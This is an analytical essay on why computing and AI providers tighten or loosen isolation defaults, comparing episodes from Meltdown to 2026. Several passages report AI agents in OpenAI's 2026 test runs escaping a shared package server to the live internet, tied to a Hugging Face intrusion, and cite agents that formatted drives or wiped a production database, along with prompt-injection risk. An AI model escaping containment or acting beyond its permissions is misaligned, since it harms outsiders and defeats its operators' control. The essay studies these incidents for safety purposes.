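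| Amazon EC2, 2009 | Physical servers | 4 years, for cache attacks | Researchers' spying on their own test machines | Amazon | None by default | No change to reverse |
| Windows fonts, 2015–2017 | Kernel | About 10 years of security bulletins | A long series of flaws, some used in attacks | Microsoft | None reported | No |
| Kernel page tables (KPTI), 2018 | Page tables | 7 months, in private | Meltdown and its publication date | Each operating system's developers | 0.1–6% expected at Netflix, more for some programs | No, but operators can turn it off |
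| Site Isolation in Chrome, 2018 | Browser processes | Years | Spectre | Google | 10–13% more memory | No |
| STIBP in Linux, 2018 | Branch predictions | Under a year | A gap in the Spectre repairs | Linux developers | Up to 50% on some programs, according to Torvalds | Yes, within weeks |
| io_uring at Google, 2023 | Kernel code | Up to 4 years | Exploits that Google had bought | Google, on its own systems | Slower input and output | None reported |
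| User namespaces in Ubuntu, 2024 | Kernel code | Up to 11 years | Google's figures on exploits | Canonical | Some programs stopped working | No, but researchers found ways round it |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Kernel | Since at least 1996 | 8.5 million crashed devices | Microsoft, within a European agreement | No stricter default by mid-2025 | No change to reverse |
| Prompt caches, 2024 | Stored work on prompts | Private notice in October 2024 | An audit and its publication date | Each provider | Less reuse | No |
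| OpenAI's package server, June 2026 | Server and credential | One month | A monitoring alert | OpenAI | None | No change to reverse |
| OpenAI's test runs, July–October 2026 | Package server, then the live internet | Two months | The Hugging Face intrusion, then a second lapse | OpenAI | 25 days of paused training; less realistic tasks | Too early to tell |

Five episodes pass all three tests for a re-tightening: KPTI, Site Isolation, io_uring, Ubuntu's user namespaces and the prompt caches. OpenAI's changes after July 2026 altered a default and involved a large sacrifice, but they are too recent to count as lasting. The Windows font sandbox lasted, but Microsoft reported no sacrifice. Linux developers withdrew the STIBP default almost immediately.

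### Harm, demonstrations, cost and control

Real harm explains little of the re-tightening. Of the six stricter defaults that people have so far kept despite their drawbacks, only OpenAI's followed a known attack on an outsider. The CrowdStrike outage did more visible damage than anything else in the table, yet nearly a year later Microsoft had announced only a private preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel. Harm may matter more than we can tell from the public record, because attacks that only read memory leave few traces and a company that finds one may not disclose it.

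A working attack or exploit came before the re-tightening in all five clear cases. With KPTI and the prompt caches, vendors also had a deadline because they knew the details would soon be public.

Percival's attack and the EC2 experiments were also working demonstrations, but they differed from Meltdown in how much they revealed and in who could respond. Developers of one encryption library could fix the leak Percival showed, but no application could protect itself from Meltdown. Similarly, an AI provider's customers could not fix the provider's cache. Demonstrations seem most likely to lead to tighter isolation when nobody can plausibly leave the problem to someone else.

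KPTI was adopted because people learned about Meltdown, not because separating page tables had become faster. Only two months before the major operating systems adopted this kind of protection, an LWN reader objected to the 5% slowdown from KAISER, KPTI's forerunner. One reader's objection is thin evidence of general opinion, and processor makers already knew about Meltdown by then, but separate page tables did not become much faster in those two months.

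Overhead does appear to limit how much isolation is practical. STIBP addressed a real leak, but it slowed some programs so much that developers dropped it as a general default. Google likewise isolated fewer websites on phones, where memory was scarce, than on desktop computers. Falling overhead better explains changes that required little sacrifice, such as the Windows font sandbox, Amazon's Firecracker and the microVMs that companies sold for agents before July 2026.

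Differences in what people controlled help explain why they acted differently on the same evidence. Google turned off io_uring on its own servers after counting the exploits, while the Linux project left it on for everyone else. In 2005, Intel, operating system developers and encryption library developers could each expect one of the others to act. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft cited its agreement with the European Commission.

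A company that controls a system does not always tighten its isolation. Amazon could have changed EC2 in 2009, and OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June 2026, but neither did. Tightening also does not seem to require a single party in charge, since several operating system makers adopted KPTI at about the same time.

The twelve cases suggest that a demonstration usually starts the change, and that cost and control determine how far it goes. This is only a hypothesis, because three of the cases come from the same discovery, Meltdown and Spectre, and two more come from Google's exploit programme.

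### Getting used to a warning

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept flying the space shuttle with known faults before it lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. She calls the process the normalization of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines as departures from norms, such as safety rules, becoming ingrained in an organisation. Before Challenger, engineers found that seals in the booster rockets were eroding. They added heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to accept the risk.

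Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision about the shuttle made sense to the people who made it because of the kind of evidence they had. Some signals were mixed, as when a flight with damage was followed by one without. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took a repeated fault as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Senior managers and safety staff depended on the engineers' own assessments, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

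Much of this resembles how OpenAI responded to eight weeks of signals. Staff saw network scanning during a hacking test, where scanning was routine. They repaired the package server in early July, as NASA had repaired its seals, and took the repair as a reason to continue. When staff investigated the server's outage that month, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know how significant the agents' shared messages were.

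The comparison with NASA is incomplete because NASA's standards slipped over years and many launches, while OpenAI may never have had a stricter standard to slip from. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames a basic design mistake, a shared server with network access, more than the models' abilities. That weakness was there before anyone became used to it, though good responses to early signals would have limited the damage.

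Vaughan's idea fits 2005 even less well, because Linux developers openly weighed the danger of sharing a core against the gain in speed and chose speed. Their choice may have been reasonable given the attacks known at the time. Years without a known theft could then have made it look safer than it was.

Vaughan also describes how safety improvements disappear. After Challenger, NASA hired more safety staff, then cut them again when its budget shrank. Forgetting is a common explanation for such reversals, and Vaughan says nobody can know how much it contributed at NASA, because outside decisions about money and goals also undid the changes. Forgetting is also a poor explanation for Linux's removal of automatic protections for sandboxes in 2022, since the developers gave detailed technical reasons.

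Johann Rehberger's December 2025 essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, applies Vaughan's idea to AI agents. Rehberger argues that a language model's output is unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what the model reads, so other software should check it before anything important happens. Companies instead let agents act on unchecked output. Because this usually goes well, they gradually reduce human oversight. Competition encourages the shortcuts, and staff eventually forget why the safeguards existed.

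Rehberger's examples include agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a production database. These show that the risk is real, but not that any one company's standards fell over time, which is what normalization means. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts comes closer to measuring normalization. Testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but the experiment tracked individuals over hours, while Vaughan studied a whole organisation over years.

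Willison (2025), linking to Rehberger's essay, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm and made headlines. The vendors in the table usually tightened defaults without waiting for a disaster, which is somewhat reassuring. But most of them were responding to a specific flaw with a specific repair. Prompt injection has no equivalent repair, because an agent needs to read outside material to do its work.

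### Drift under pressure

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave a more mechanical account in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictures work as movement inside a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and workers avoid excessive effort by finding easier methods. Both pressures push work toward the accident boundary, even if nobody intends to take a risk.

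Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Different people dealt with its design, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking. Each tried to work efficiently, and none could see how their decisions combined to make the ship less stable. Adding layers of defence does not remove this problem, because a fault in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The layers can therefore decay until an ordinary mistake causes an accident.

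Drift describes OpenAI's shared credential and package server rather well. Each made the research easier to run, and the weakness came from combining them. Drift also fits some changes in Linux, where complaints about speed led developers to narrow the protections they applied automatically.

Rasmussen thought that safety campaigns could push in the opposite direction, but only while they continued. If so, KPTI should have eroded by now, because the alarm of 2018 is long past. Yet it remains the default on the processors that need it, probably in part because hardware designers made newer processors immune to Meltdown. Those processors avoid the slowdown, so each year fewer people have a reason to object to KPTI, and the pressure for speed weakens without anyone having to keep up the alarm.

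People can also use up a new safety margin by taking more risks. Rasmussen mentions anti-lock brakes and radar as examples. Sandboxes for coding agents may have a similar effect, since Anthropic and Cursor promoted them as a way to let agents do more without asking. A sandboxed agent could still be safer overall, but by less than if people supervised it as closely as before.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to show people where work becomes dangerous and let them practise near that limit. The Linux settings of 2025, in which an administrator specifies who might attack whom, follow a similar principle. His model describes the direction of drift better than it predicts when the drift will end. He also insisted that each type of hazard needs its own analysis, so a model built around ferries and factories can only suggest what to look for in a data centre.

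### Sudden events and the people who pay

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden event that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference draft that revises Birkland's earlier theory, describes potential focusing events as rare, harmful, concentrated on a particular community, and known to leaders and the public at the same time. After such an event, people who already favour a solution have a short time to present it as the answer.

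Ready-made fixes mattered in several of the twelve episodes. KAISER and Site Isolation both existed before Meltdown and Spectre became public. MicroVMs had been in commercial use for years when OpenAI required them, on the same day it linked its models to the Hugging Face intrusion. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft still had to develop a fast, hard-to-disable replacement for kernel access. The lack of a ready-made fix explains the weak response to that outage better than a lack of harm or attention does.

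*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a natural disaster or industrial accident. Amazon tried to contain one in 2009 when it called the side-channel attacks on EC2 hypothetical.

Birkland acknowledges that a focusing event may lead to no change at all, and that nobody can tell how much it focused attention until its effects appear. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but only in combination with other causes. Calling Meltdown a focusing event because defaults changed afterwards would be circular, since it doesn't explain why they changed. Judged by what people could see at the time, the CrowdStrike outage was a much better candidate, because Meltdown had no known victims.

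Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) predicts trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a cash machine had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered more fraud than American banks, although they spent more on security.

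Anderson's argument explains the split over io_uring. Google stood to lose from an attack on its servers and from the slowdown if it turned the feature off, so it had reason to weigh both. The Linux developers served many users with different needs and would have borne few of the losses themselves. In EC2, a leak would have hurt customers first, while separating customers would have left Amazon paying for emptier machines. Amazon offered dedicated machines at a higher price, leaving customers to decide how much protection to buy.

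The same reasoning suggests why OpenAI had weak incentives to tighten isolation before July 2026. Its researchers benefited from convenient shared services, and much of the damage from an escape could fall on strangers. After the intrusion, OpenAI faced public criticism and the possibility of a worse incident, which made the old arrangement more harmful to OpenAI too.

Incentives explain timing less well, because they usually change slowly. Google had much the same reason to protect its servers in 2019, when io_uring arrived, as in 2023, but by 2023 it had learned how many exploits used the feature.

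### What companies do after a breach

Two studies compared companies that suffered security incidents with companies that did not. Both test whether harm changes behaviour and do not rely on a few famous cases, but neither concerns isolation or software defaults.

*Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) linked reports of breaches to online job advertisements. After a breach, companies became two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job. The effect was clearest three months after the announcement and did not appear when the stolen data was on paper or in another physical form. Advertisements for legal and public relations staff rose by a similar amount, so companies were recruiting to manage the consequences as well as to prevent another breach.

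When a breach attracted many news reports and internet searches, companies shifted their hiring toward security. This effect of publicity fits the cases in which vendors faced a publication date. But most breaches received little attention, and the evidence comes from job advertisements, which show only an intention to hire.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of twelve categories of security product each organisation used.

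| Organisations | Average categories in 2018 | Average categories in 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| Not attacked | 2.01 | 3.59 | 1.58 |

The method subtracts the second increase from the first:

effect of an attack = 2.44 − 1.58 = 0.86 categories

If we take the figures at face value, about two-thirds of the victims' increase would have happened without an attack, which supports the idea of a general upward trend that incidents add to. But in four core categories, including firewalls and the control of user accounts, the victims' average rose from 1.31 to 1.91 while the other organisations' average stayed almost flat.

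The size of the general trend is uncertain because the database changed how it classified products between 2018 and 2022. The change affects both groups, so it distorts the comparison between them less. The organisations that were not attacked may also have bought protection because they had read about the victims, in which case some of the apparent trend was a response to incidents.

Hajizada and colleagues also review research that found companies invested more in security when a breach was expensive or when outsiders discovered it. Outsiders also found most of the flaws behind the five clear re-tightenings. A company can more easily put off dealing with a problem that only its own staff know about, as OpenAI did in June 2026, than one that somebody else is about to publish.

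### A cycle or a ratchet?

In 1968, long before most of these events, T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described a recurring cycle in computer design that they called the "wheel of reincarnation". They had tried to build a processor to draw pictures on a screen, starting with a simple device that took work away from the main computer. They kept adding useful features until the device was a full computer, and then felt the need for another simple device to take work away from it.

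The designers gained an additional computer with each turn of their wheel, so they never returned exactly to the starting point. In some cases, isolation also came back in a different form. Windows drew its fonts outside the kernel until 1996, then inside it, and outside again by 2017. But the process that drew them before 1996 had special privileges, while its successor had almost none. Browsers also brought back memory shared between threads after putting websites in separate processes.

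The comparison is imperfect because Myer and Sutherland were describing a series of sensible improvements, none prompted by an attack or accident. People also disagree about whether the original wheel still turns. In TUHS's *Origins of the frame buffer device* (2023), a mailing-list discussion about the history of Unix, Rob Pike wrote that its bearings had "rusted solid" about a decade earlier. Another participant thought the history of graphics processors showed that it had kept turning for decades.

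In a true cycle of isolation, people would loosen a boundary, tighten it after some event, and loosen it again as the memory faded. Few episodes in the table have gone that far. Font handling took about twenty years to lose its isolation and regain it. STIBP was turned on and off within weeks because it slowed programs down, which was too soon for anyone to have forgotten the reason for it. Virtual machines declined early on because people who owned cheap personal computers had less need to share a machine.

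Separation may work more like a ratchet, which rarely slips back. The oldest boundaries support this view. Randal describes papers from the early 1970s which proposed that the host no longer needed a separate privileged kernel, because virtual machines isolated users well enough. The proposal overlooked a common way of dividing memory and could not work as written. The privileged kernel was also so well established by then that giving it up was almost heresy. Fifty years later, operating systems still have a privileged kernel, and processes still have private address spaces.

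Some protections have been weakened, however. Linux developers narrowed the system's automatic protection for sandboxes in 2022, and Canonical removed a layer of protection from Intel's graphics software in 2025. More importantly, engineers keep adding new things to share. Linux gained user namespaces in 2013 and io_uring in 2019, and AI providers later began reusing work across customers' prompts. Each addition opened a new route between programs or customers while the older boundaries stayed in place. If each new kind of sharing starts out loosely protected and is then usually only tightened, the overall history would still look much like a cycle.

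Memorable cases can mislead in another way. Researchers publish so many flaws that almost any new default will follow one. If incidents happen at random and have no influence, the chance that a change falls soon after at least one of them is:

chance of coincidence = 1 − e^(−incidents per month × months counted)

Suppose notable flaws become public at random, once every four months on average, and an observer counts any change within the next three months as a response. An unrelated change then has a 53% chance of being counted as a response. With one notable flaw a month, the chance is 95%. Timing alone is therefore poor evidence that a flaw caused a change. The evidence is stronger for KPTI and the prompt caches because the vendors received private reports about the exact leaks that they closed.

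### Records that could settle it

Researchers could get better evidence by tracking every important isolation default in a fixed list of systems, such as the main operating systems, browsers and cloud services. For each month, they would record whether the default became stricter, looser or stayed the same, how much it slowed the system, any working attack the vendor knew about, and who could change the default. Months in which an attack appeared but the default stayed the same would be as important as the famous reversals.

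If demonstrated attacks drive re-tightening, stricter defaults should become more common after an attack even when isolation slows systems as much as before. If re-tightening happens because isolation has come to slow systems less, stricter defaults should follow drops in the slowdown, with or without an attack. In a cycle, looser defaults would also become more likely as time passes since the last attack, whereas in a ratchet they would stay rare.

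Demonstrating an attack can also lead to isolation that slows machines less, so it is hard to tell which of the two prompted a re-tightening. After Meltdown, Intel changed its processors, and the new ones avoided the slowdown that KPTI had caused. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying the first months after a discovery, before new hardware arrives, and comparing machines that the same fix slows by different amounts.

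Defaults also don't show which settings people use. An administrator can turn off most of Linux's processor protections with a single option, and nobody outside the large operators knows how many have done so. A yearly count of machines with these protections turned off, starting from 2019, would show whether administrators become less cautious as time passes after an alarm. Public code histories show when many defaults changed. Cloud companies and software vendors would have to supply the rest of the data, including when they first learned of each flaw and which repairs they considered too expensive.
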